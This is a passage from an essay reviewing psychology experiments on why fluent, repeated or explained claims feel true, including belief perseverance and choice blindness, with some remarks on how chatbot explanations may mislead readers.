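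Reber and Unkelbach also make a more formal argument from Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true)P(true) / [P(fluent | true)P(true) + P(fluent | false)P(false)]

If meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false, then for statements you have met before, the fluency terms in Bayes' rule cancel, leaving P(true | fluent) = P(true). If 90% of the statements you have met were true, then 90% of the fluent ones among them are true, and you do better than chance by leaning towards believing them.

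This argument supports trusting what one has heard before, but it doesn't show that ease is a sign of truth. If true and false statements are equally fluent, a reader who accepts every familiar statement is right 90% of the time, and attending to ease cannot improve on that. Ease is evidence of truth only to the extent that true statements are more fluent than false ones. Even then, a fluent statement may probably be false. A reviewer of the paper gave an example that covers all possible statements, of which one in a thousand is true. A true statement has a one-in-three chance of being fluent, and a false one has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Fluency then raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%, which still leaves it more likely to be false.

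People can also learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach first showed participants statements they knew to be true or false, using colour contrast to make some easier to read than others. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. This group later judged hard-to-read statements to be true more often than easy ones. The reversal also carried over to statements made easier by repetition. This fits the idea that people normally trust ease because, in their experience, it has accompanied truth.

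That experience may be a poor guide to generated text. The argument about the pyramid fails if people all copy the same mistake instead of making different ones. A language model can give the same wrong height to thousands of users, who may then see it again in what other users write. The model's prose can also be just as smooth when the figure is wrong, which raises P(fluent | false) even though the readers' habit hasn't changed.

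Repetition may even make people believe they already knew something they were told. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports a study in the journal *Cognition* in which participants came to feel that they had known repeated information before the experiment. People who feel this way would have little reason to check a claim, because it would no longer seem to come from a source that could be wrong.

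### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

In Schwarz's account, people infer truth from a feeling. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following the philosopher Spinoza, made the stronger claim that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it and only afterwards, with some effort, reject it if it is false. Descartes, by contrast, held that people understand a statement first and then decide whether to accept it.

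The two views predict different mistakes when something interrupts the reader. If Descartes was right, an interruption should make readers similarly worse at judging true and false statements. If Spinoza was right, readers should still judge true statements correctly, because they already believe them, but should mistake some false ones for true.

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) showed students supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", and told them just after each one whether it was true or false. On some trials, a tone interrupted the students and they had to press a button. When they later tried to recall which definitions were true, the interruption had hardly affected their answers for true definitions (58% correct with it, 55% without), but it cut correct answers for false ones from 55% to 35%.

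In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) extended the experiment to a more serious decision. All the students read crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Students who also had to search for digits on the screen recommended about 11 years if the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about 6 years if they made it sound milder. Students without the extra task recommended about 7 and 6 years respectively.

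Pennycook and colleagues suggest that such a starting bias could help explain why people see profundity in random sentences. They also note that the earlier experiments used meaningful claims, such as "The heart produces all mental activity", so Gilbert's results did not test this extension of his idea.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) challenged the idea itself in *Believe It or Not*. They pointed out that the statements in the Hopi experiment were uninformative when false. If a monishna is not a star, it could be almost anything, so the student has little to remember except the pairing of "monishna" and "star". By contrast, learning that a man does not own a television suggests something about how he lives. When they used statements that were informative even when false, interrupting people no longer made them forget that the statements were false.

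In *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, Street and Richardson (2015) argued that people who have to choose between "true" and "false" may guess "true" when they have no opinion. When Street and Richardson repeated part of the Hopi experiment and let participants say they were unsure, the lean towards "true" largely disappeared. Such a guess is still a form of acceptance bias, and it would matter wherever people must make a yes-or-no decision, but it does not show that they believed the statement when they read it.

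In *Plausibility Matters*, Vorms, Harris, Topf and Hahn (2022) ran a preregistered replication of the Hopi experiment in which they also varied how plausible the statements were. They found the bias towards "true" for plausible statements, but interrupted participants tended to treat implausible ones as false. This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's theory, in which people accept a statement before they assess its plausibility.

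People can therefore probably understand a claim without believing it. The evidence is stronger for the narrower finding that distraction makes it harder to remember that a plausible claim is false. That finding still gives some cause for concern about generated text, because Gilbert's students lost track of falsehoods even when these had been clearly marked. Chatbot users usually get no such marks, so they have to question a claim themselves and then remember their doubt.

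### Details that look like an explanation

Readers often want to know why something is so, which requires judging whether the reasons given explain it. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) studied a case in which this should be fairly easy. They described psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. For some readers, the researchers added that brain scans showed frontal lobe circuits were involved, which improved neither explanation.

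People without training in neuroscience rated good explanations about 0.9 on a scale from −3 to +3, with or without the extra sentence about brain scans. The sentence raised ratings of bad explanations from about −0.7 to 0.2, which reduced the gap between good and bad explanations from about 1.6 points to 0.7. Only the bad explanations gained, so readers had become worse at telling the two apart, not just more lenient. The sentence also misled students on a cognitive neuroscience course, but not experts.

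Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) showed in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* that the effect extends beyond neuroscience to other sciences, where people also preferred explanations that included irrelevant details from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy*, combined 60 experiments and found a small effect that varied considerably between them. It was stronger for ratings of satisfaction and understanding than for ratings of persuasiveness or mock jurors' verdicts. Irrelevant detail may therefore affect people's sense of understanding more than their decisions. The effect was also stronger for text than for brain images, which is relevant to chatbots because they mostly produce text.

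Mathematics can make a similar impression. For *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts, one of which had an extra sentence containing an irrelevant equation. About 62% of those from the humanities and social sciences rated the abstract with the equation higher, compared with 46% of those from mathematics, science and technology. These groups had 84 and 69 members, so the gap is only about twice its standard error. The study is reasonable evidence that an equation can impress people who don't expect to follow it, but weaker evidence that technical training protects against this.

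*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes a famous experiment on empty reasons, in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. The person gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
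| 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

Popular accounts often report only the first row. When the favour was larger, the empty reason had no effect, so people seem to have paid attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them more. The first row also comes from only 15 people in each of two groups, of whom 9 (60%) and 14 (93%) agreed. An exact test on those counts gives a two-sided p of about 0.08, which is weak evidence for such a well-known claim. In *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) repeated parts of the experiment and found that people responded to the quality of the reason even for small requests. They were less willing to help someone who just didn't want to wait.

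Letting a stranger make five copies is also different from believing a claim, and the experiment measures politeness at least as much as judgement. Weisberg and colleagues asked people to evaluate explanations directly, so their study is much better evidence that people can judge an explanation by its form instead of its content.

### Feeling that one understands

A satisfied reader may feel able to explain the subject to someone else. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested this feeling in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and when they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

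The first group had only 16 graduate students, but the result recurred in larger groups and with other materials. To test whether any hard question makes people more modest, Rozenblit and Keil also asked about film plots and about how to do things such as baking cookies. Ratings for these held up after people tried to explain what they knew, so the illusion mainly concerns how things work. People know what a lock does and can name a few of its parts, and they mistake this for knowing how the parts produce the result. When a device is in front of them, they can also work out some of the steps by looking at it, and may count this as something they already knew.

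Crawford and Ruscio (2021) found that people also felt they understood political policies less well after trying to explain how the policies work, but their opinions were no less extreme. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications with 1,054 participants in total.

A chatbot's explanation could plausibly make the illusion worse, because the reader can see each step on the screen and may think she understands how they connect. The evidence so far is mixed. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic either from a language model's summary or from ordinary web links. People who had read the summary gave sparser advice afterwards. But they also reported that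 they had learned less deeply, so they had noticed at least part of the difference.

*AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026) reports overconfidence in a different task. In the study, 246 people used a chatbot to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison group that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. They misjudged how well they had done with help, which is not quite the same as misjudging how well they understood the chatbot's reasons.

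Neither team used Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, which would suit the question well. Participants would rate their understanding of a mechanism, read a chatbot's explanation, and rate it again. They would then close the chat, explain the mechanism in writing from memory, and give a final rating. Ratings could rise after reading because people do learn from good explanations. To tell whether the higher ratings were inflated, the researchers would have to score the written answers and include some explanations that were fluent but wrong.

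## Why explaining a claim makes it more believable

In 1949, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a study of more than 600,000 soldiers from the Second World War and presented the opposite of several of its findings as if they were the real results. He wrote that better educated men showed more neurotic symptoms than less educated ones, that men from the country were in better spirits than men from cities, and that Southerners coped better than Northerners with the climate of the South Sea Islands. He asked why anyone should spend so much money establishing such obvious facts, and only then revealed that he had reversed them. Grogan-Kaylor reproduces the passage in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*.

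The trick works because readers can think of a reason for each false finding with almost no effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, supplies several in Read the Sequences' *Hindsight Devalues Science*. Intellectuals were less prepared for battle than street-smart men, for instance, and Southerners were used to hot weather. But the real findings are just as easy to explain. Schooling might help a man put hardship in perspective, and the islands might have been hotter than anything either group knew. (The researchers had found no difference between Southerners and Northerners, so "opposite" is a slight exaggeration in that case.)

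A reader who can't check a claim will often ask whether it makes sense, which in practice tends to mean whether she can think of a reason for it. Lazarsfeld's list suggests that she can usually think of one, even if the claim is false.

### Obvious either way

Daphna Baratz tested this at Stanford University in 1983 with pairs of supposed findings, where one was true and the other was its opposite. One true finding was that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. According to Read the Sequences, students said they "would have predicted" either version.

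Psychologists call the general tendency hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out overestimate how well they would have predicted it. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1977 experiment in which Slovic and Fischhoff had people read how several studies worked. Those who also learned the results found them less surprising, and more likely to recur if the study were repeated, than people who considered the same results as possibilities. Another team replicated this in 2021. The finding is narrower than Baratz's because it concerns how people see an outcome they know about, not whether they would have accepted the opposite one.

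The bias also affects plain facts. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976), 40 people saw 25 general knowledge questions with the right answers marked, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and had to respond as they would have without the answers. On 19 of the 25 questions, they gave the right answer a higher probability than people who had answered unaided. Another 40 people answered the questions first, saw the right answers later, and then tried to remember their own choices. In 52 of their 79 mistakes, they remembered being right when they had been wrong. A comparison group that never saw the answers did so in 40 of its 86 mistakes.

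Fischhoff thought that people who learn a fact immediately fit it in with what they already know about the subject, without noticing, and then cannot easily undo this. Telling participants about the bias made little difference. If he is right, giving people an explanation should strengthen the effect by doing some of the fitting for them. Munnich and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Wong that supports this. Participants read about 12 studies of teaching methods, with either the real result or its opposite, and found the results more obvious when an explanation came with them.

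### How explaining a claim raises belief in it

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility, and found that doing so made them more confident that it was true. He attributed the effect to how people approach the task. The hypothesis that cows give more milk when they listen to classical music, mentioned by Tešić and Hahn (2023) in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, illustrates this. Someone who has to explain it first assumes temporarily that it is true, then checks how well it fits what she knows about cows and music. Music can be calming, and a nervous animal probably gives less milk. Since this fits the hypothesis, she has her explanation and stops looking.

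She has not yet supposed that music makes no difference and checked how well the same facts fit that idea. They would fit perfectly well, because there would be calming music and nervous cows even if Mozart had never increased a farm's milk yield. So when somebody asks her how likely it is that the claim is true, she is still looking at the evidence as if it were. Hirt and Markman (1995) note in *Multiple Explanation* that, in Koehler's account, treating a claim as true also affects how people interpret evidence and what further evidence they look for.

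Koehler's idea resembles Gilbert's claim that people believe a statement as they understand it, but it assumes less. In Koehler's account, a person explaining a claim knows she is only supposing it is true, and her mistake is not supposing the alternative as well. The evidence against Gilbert's theory therefore doesn't count against Koehler's.

Hirt and Markman describe an older and more widely held account. People often judge how likely something is by how easily supporting examples or arguments come to mind, and someone who has just explained a claim can easily recall arguments for it. On this view, the explanation effect occurs because people take that ease as a sign of truth. The two accounts mostly predict the same results, and both may be partly right.

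### Explaining events that may never happen

In 1977, Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to write down why a particular event, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have happened later in a patient's life. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but Hirt and Markman report that those who had explained it considered it more likely to happen to that patient.

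Participants learned nothing about the patient from being asked to explain a suicide, because the experimenters had picked the event, so any change in belief must have come from explaining it. Other researchers have since found the same effect with elections, sporting events and people's own performance. In one experiment, people who explained why they might do well on a set of anagrams came to expect that they would. In another, the added confidence was still there a week later.

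Munnich and colleagues found much less of an effect. They gave descriptions of four psychological studies to 112 online workers and later to 166 psychology students. Some participants explained why a result might have occurred without knowing it was the real one, others learned the real result and explained it, and others read the result with an explanation. The groups differed little, and not consistently, in how surprising they found the results or how likely they thought it was that a repeat study would confirm them. But all three groups had written or read an explanation of the real result, and all had also explained an alternative result before giving their ratings, which usually weakens the effect. Without a group that had no explanation, these results are weak evidence against Koehler.

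### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

An explanation can sustain a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) demonstrated it in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, in two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. They gave participants false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then explained that the feedback had been random. Participants who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they did badly.

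*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether the same happens with beliefs about the world, and whether explanations are partly responsible. In the first experiment, 60 Stanford students each read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including each man's answers on a risk-taking test. The successful man took risks in half the booklets and was cautious in the other half. Every student wrote a page explaining the relationship between risk-taking and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had invented the evidence, that other students had received evidence for the opposite relationship, and that nobody on the research team knew the true one. A control group of ten was not told which firefighters had succeeded.

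All the students then estimated what percentage of risky answers successful and unsuccessful firefighters would give. Students who had read about the successful risk-taker, and then learned that the evidence was invented, still thought that successful firefighters would give 36 percentage points more risky answers than unsuccessful ones. Students who had read about the successful cautious man put the difference at −1.3 points. The control group's average was 25.5, so this group had moved well away from what they would probably have thought otherwise.

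Anderson and colleagues write that discrediting the evidence had only a minimal effect, but this seems too strong. Students who never learned that the evidence was invented gave average estimates of 51.8 and −14.2, a gap of 66 points. Among students who did learn this, the gap was about 37 points. The reduction was not statistically significant on the three measures of belief combined, but the groups that never learned the truth had only ten students each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

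The second experiment, with 60 more students, tested the role of explanation directly. Some students explained the relationship before learning that the evidence was invented, while others learned this without explaining anything. The table shows the gap between the "risk-taker" and "cautious" groups on each measure. A larger gap means that more of the planted belief remained.

| | Estimates for firefighters in general | Estimates for new test questions | Predictions for four new trainees |
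|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not discredited, no explanation written | 111.4 | 80.6 | 5.2 |
| Evidence discredited after writing an explanation | 74.3 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Evidence discredited, no explanation written | 53.5 | 36.0 | 0.8 |

On estimates for firefighters in general, about 48% of the original gap remained among students who had not written an explanation and 67% among those who had. For new test questions, the figures were 45% and 84%. Writing an explanation made a statistically significant difference on the three measures combined, though not on the first alone. This is good evidence that explaining strengthens perseverance, but the effect's size is uncertain because each group had only ten students. On the first measure, the whole difference came from the "cautious" groups. Perhaps students already had the story of the daring firefighter in mind and needed prompting only to think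 of the careful one.

The students' explanations suggest why discrediting the evidence was not enough to undo their beliefs. Some wrote that a good firefighter braves great danger to save people while a bad one stands by, and others that a good firefighter weighs the risks before he acts. These general points about fighting fires could still be true even if the two firefighters in the case studies did not exist. Other students only restated the case studies, so they had no other support for their belief when they learned that the cases were invented. In the first experiment, students who had given general reasons kept much more of their belief. The second experiment showed a weaker, statistically non-significant tendency in the same direction.

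The students probably understood and trusted what the experimenters told them. In interviews afterwards, they described it accurately and nobody expressed doubts. They just thought the relationship they had read about was the real one. One student warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although half the participants had received evidence for a negative relationship.

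Anderson and colleagues do not say that it is always irrational to keep a belief in this way. A bad example can draw attention to a good reason that someone had overlooked, and the reason is still good when the example turns out to be false. But the reason the students found depended on the booklet they had received, and the two groups ended up with conflicting beliefs, so at least one group must have been wrong. They had thought of a decent argument for one side but seem to have given too little weight to a similarly decent argument for the other.

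### Giving reasons can make judgement worse

The firefighter experiments had no right answer for checking the students' beliefs. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, used a task in which some answers were better than others, so they could look for a change in how well students told better answers from worse ones, as well as a general rise in acceptance. Students read pairs of short stories and rated how sound each match was from 1 to 5.

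In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk realises that he wants feathers for his arrows and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A sound analogy has the same plot with different characters. In it, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell the attacker its advanced computers, and receives a promise of peace. In a superficial match, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for the same promise, but he shoots her anyway. A close match has a similar plot and characters, while a poor match shares only individual actions, such as an attack.

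Before rating each pair, some students wrote their reasons for the rating they were about to give. Others did a crossword first, and in the second experiment another group rated the pairs immediately. For that experiment, the table combines the crossword and immediate-rating groups.

| Kind of match | Experiment 1, no reasons | Experiment 1, reasons | Experiment 2, no reasons | Experiment 2, reasons |
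|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.25 | 4.4 |
| Sound analogy | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.85 | 3.9 |
| Superficial | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Poor | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

In the first experiment, with 72 students, writing reasons raised the ratings of all four kinds, so the effect was mostly a rise in leniency. In the second, with 128 students, writing reasons hardly changed the ratings of sound analogies but raised those of superficial ones by about 0.6 points. The gap between the two shrank from about 0.95 to 0.4 points, which means that students who gave reasons became worse at telling good analogies from bad ones.

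The evidence for lower discrimination is weaker than the evidence for leniency. Sieck and colleagues found a significant loss only in the second experiment, and only with a one-tailed test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction (p = 0.03). When they combined both experiments, they put the probability of a real loss at about 97%, but described the loss as small. Even so, giving reasons clearly did not make the students better judges, though most people would have expected it to.

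The students' written reasons fit Koehler's account well. In the first experiment, each student mentioned about 46 similarities and only 7 differences across the 12 pairs, as one would expect if they assumed the stories matched and looked for support. Between a third and two fifths of their claims that two stories shared a deeper plot were wrong. But looking for reasons can't be the whole explanation, because another group, who only wrote down what they remembered of the first story, also gave higher ratings than the comparison group, though the rise was smaller. Recalling the first story may have made its similarities to the second easier to notice, as the older account based on ease would predict.

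### How much an explanation should count

Finding an explanation is evidence for a claim, but often very weak evidence. Let E be the event that a reader who looks for an explanation finds one. Bayes' theorem applies to E as it did to fluency. For a reader who starts out undecided, so that P(true) is 0.5, it simplifies to:

P(true | E) = P(E | true) / [P(E | true) + P(E | false)]

Suppose the reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and then finds an explanation for it. If she would find explanations for 95% of true claims of this kind and 90% of false ones, her belief should rise only from 0.50 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. But if she assumes that she could explain only 30% of the false claims, she will calculate 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 0.76. Her arithmetic is right, but she has underestimated how easily she could explain a false claim.

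A reader who accepts every claim she can explain has the same hit rate of 0.95 and false-acceptance rate of 0.90, which give a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.36 and a bias score (c) of about −1.46. She accepts nearly everything and can barely tell true claims from false ones. If her false-acceptance rate were 0.30, as she thinks, her d′ would be about 2.17, and her rule would separate true claims from false ones well.

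These probabilities are invented, but the experiments suggest that people make this kind of mistake. Baratz's students considered true and reversed findings equally predictable, which would be surprising if they could explain only the true ones. In Koehler's account, people are likely to underestimate P(E | false) because they never suppose the claim is false when they consider the evidence.

If evidence E is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, so that P(E | true) = P(E | false), it should not change belief in the claim. Yudkowsky makes this point when he writes that someone who can explain any outcome equally well has no knowledge. For example, a theory that could explain equally well why Southerners cope better with the heat or why they cope worse gives no reason to expect either.

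Failing to find an explanation can be more informative than finding one. With the first set of numbers, the reader fails to explain 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so a failure should lower her belief from 0.5 to about 0.33, while a success should raise it only to 0.51. She will fail on fewer than one claim in ten, but a reader who feels puzzled by a claim should take that seriously instead of looking for a cleverer explanation.

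P(E | false) also depends on the reader and the subject. A plumber who hears a wrong account of why a boiler failed may be unable to make sense of it, because she knows how the parts constrain each other. If she can explain a claim about boilers, that is fairly good evidence that the claim is true. Most people don't know of any such constraints on how soldiers respond to the tropics, so they can explain whatever they hear. An intelligent, widely read person may be at a particular disadvantage on an unfamiliar subject, because she has more material for explaining a false claim.

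Explaining a claim can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. The person explaining why music might increase milk production already knew that music can be calming. If she took this into account when she first judged the claim, remembering it gives her no new reason to believe the claim. She should become more confident only if she had overlooked something relevant, and even then she should consider what evidence against the claim she might also have overlooked.

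### Why explaining is still worth doing

Explaining can still help people learn and solve problems. Sieck and colleagues cite studies in which students learned more when they explained worked examples to themselves, and one in which people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when they had to give a reason for each move. Tešić and Hahn cite work suggesting that producing an explanation can help people learn even when the explanation is wrong.

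Sieck and colleagues suggest that giving reasons directs attention to whatever people can put into words. This helps when the important features are easy to describe, as with the rules for moving a disc. It can do harm when they are hard to describe, because people write about less important features and give those too much weight. The students who compared stories could easily write that both contained a bird, but found it harder to describe a shared plot.

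The learning studies also differ from the firefighter experiments in where the material comes from. A student explaining a textbook example can usually assume it is correct and only needs to learn how the solution works, so becoming more certain of it does her little harm. When a claim may well be false, explaining it can help her understand the idea but also give her unjustified confidence in it.

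### When an explanation is evidence about its source

In the cases so far, readers mostly made up their own explanations. An explanation from someone else can tell them more. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, argue that "E because C" conveys more than that C and E happened and that C caused E. For instance, if a forester says that a fire spread because the summer was dry, a listener may reasonably infer that most summers there are wetter. An explanation may also show that the speaker knows the subject, which would be a good reason to believe the claim itself.

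Tešić and Hahn ran five experiments to test whether everyday explanations make claims more believable. In the first, 130 people read claims such as that the Black Death ended mainly because of quarantines. Some also read an explanation, in this case that people stayed at home and the rich fled to the country. Average confidence in the claims was 58.9% without explanations and 70.0% with them.

In later experiments, a speaker made each claim in a short dialogue, and participants also rated how reliable the speaker was. Among 52 people, explanations raised the average reliability rating from 45% to 58%. To make sure participants weren't just giving the same answer twice, Tešić and Hahn then asked 121 new people to rate only the claim or only the speaker. Explanations still raised both ratings. In the last and largest experiment, with 959 people, they varied whether the speaker was an expert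 or a novice.

| Speaker | Confidence without an explanation | Confidence with an explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 49.0% | 60.25% | 11.25 points |
| Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% | 5.2 points |

An explanation made a claim more believable by about twice as much when it came from a novice as when it came from an expert. This makes sense if listeners treat an explanation partly as a sign that the speaker knows the subject, because they already expect an expert to know it.

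A small calculation shows how such an inference could be justified. Suppose that half of all speakers know the subject, and that those who do are right 95% of the time while the rest are right 50% of the time. A listener should then have 72.5% confidence in a claim from an unknown speaker. Suppose also that 90% of knowledgeable speakers can give a good explanation, compared with 30% of the others. If the speaker gives one, the probability that she knows the subject rises from 50% to 75%, and confidence in her claim should rise to about 84%. If she already had a 90% chance of knowing the subject, confidence should rise only from 90.5% to about 93%, so here too the gain is smaller for experts. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the explanation is evidence for the claim only because it is evidence that the speaker knows the subject.

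Tešić and Hahn's evidence that people reason this way is suggestive but not conclusive. In the experiment with 52 people, changes in ratings of the speaker's reliability accounted statistically for about 90% of the effect of explanations on confidence. But the influence could also run the other way, because people who find a claim convincing may think better of the speaker for having made it. The large experiment shows that expertise affects confidence, but it doesn't show that explanations work mainly by making speakers seem knowledgeable.

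Tešić and Hahn's five experiments measured belief but didn't test whether the participants were right to be more confident. The experiments used only explanations that earlier participants had rated as good.

Their defence of explanation also works only if speakers who know the subject are more likely to give a good explanation than speakers who don't. If 90% of ignorant speakers could also produce one, the listener's confidence should stay at 72.5% however convincing the explanation is. The condition often holds when people talk about their work, because it is hard to improvise a detailed account of a trade one has never learned, and follow-up questions tend to expose anyone who tries. It fails for a barrister who explains why her client is innocent, because she would offer an explanation even if he were guilty. It also fails for a language model to the extent that the model can write as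 good a rationale for a wrong answer as for a right one.

The listener must also be able to recognise a good explanation. Tešić and Hahn suggest that sentences about irrelevant neuroscience may have impressed readers in Weisberg's study because they made the explanation seem to come from an expert. Readers could reasonably infer this if only experts could write such sentences, but Weisberg's team had added them to both good and bad explanations.

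## How people defend judgements they did not make

The students who explained why daring firefighters succeed knew the claim came from an experimenter. People can also defend a claim because they mistake it for their own. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden produced this mistake by secretly replacing what people had chosen with what they had rejected, then asking them to explain their choice.

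### The swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the experimenter held up two cards and the participant pointed to the more attractive face. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid one across the table. On six trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

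On three of those six, the experimenter gave the participant the photograph of the face they had rejected. The experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one and used sleight of hand to slide the wrong photograph across while a sleeve covered the other card.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, excluding two participants who saw through a clumsily performed trick. They did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose than with two or five seconds, but no better when the two faces were less alike. The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions and finally described the trick. Including the swaps they picked out at this stage, participants had noticed at most 26%. Among those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

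How often people notice a swap varies with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but 18% of swaps between sad ones, counting those they identified later.

### What the reasons referred to

Some explanations could only have been about the new face. In one of the researchers' examples, a man who chose a blonde woman says he picked her for her dark hair. Others could only have been about the original face, as when a man holding a picture of a solemn woman says he chose her because she smiled. Many, such as "she has a nice face", were too general to assign to either.

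Three raters who did not know which trials involved a swap compared these explanations with ones people gave for faces they had chosen. They found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of those explanations.

Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, confabulation could be the norm, and anyone who claims a report is truthful would have to argue for it. Their results support this only weakly. The explanations averaged under 40 characters, so true and invented reasons had little room to differ. A man who praises the nice face of a woman he did choose may also be right about why he chose her. The comparison does show that an outsider can't tell from how such an explanation sounds whether it is faithful.

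### Reversed moral opinions

A preference between two strangers' faces matters little to most people. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some statements were on a slip of paper covering their opposites. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed the opposite statements. If a person had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale, her rating was now beside the claim that it should be permitted.

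The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning. Participants caught slightly under half of the reversals, and usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Participants caught more reversals of strong opinions, but still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

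Three raters then read the transcripts without knowing the original answers and judged which position each person was defending. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The more extreme the reversed answer, the more strongly people tended to argue for it, with a correlation of 0.71.

### Whether the false answer lasts

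Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, examined how altered answers affected people's later views. In two experiments, 140 and 232 people marked their views on Swedish political proposals on a tablet, using a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four answers with each participant. The software had moved two of them to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read the answers out and said what each answer meant, while the others also gave reasons. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

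Participants accepted about half of the false answers in each experiment. The table shows the average movement towards the false answer, in points, calculated by adding up the coefficients from the researchers' combined analysis.

| Group and response to the false answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read out only, accepted | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Also gave reasons, accepted | 30.3 | 20.2 |
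| Read out only, corrected | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Also gave reasons, corrected | 3.9 | 1.7 |

A week later, people were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original answer for 41% of the false answers they had accepted in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For answers the software had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

The table probably exaggerates the effect, because people who accepted a false answer had been less sure of their original view. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the software chose at random which to alter. After a few minutes, the altered answers had moved about 12 or 13 points further than the unaltered ones. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. A false answer can therefore become part of a person's view, though by then most of the average change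 had faded in the first experiment and a good part of it in the second.

The effect of giving reasons is less certain. In both experiments, people who gave reasons corrected about ten percentage points more of the false answers than people who did not. That difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, explaining an answer helped some people notice that it wasn't theirs, and those who still accepted it may have had especially weak views to begin with. Across all altered answers, people who gave reasons moved only about 3 points further, a difference that was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not move further either. The pattern in the table fits the firefighter experiments, but these results make it weaker evidence than it looks.

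Whether the change lasts may also depend on what people are judging. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) studied swapped faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* and found a change in preference, but Strandberg and colleagues report that this change had disappeared a week later.

### The identical stockings

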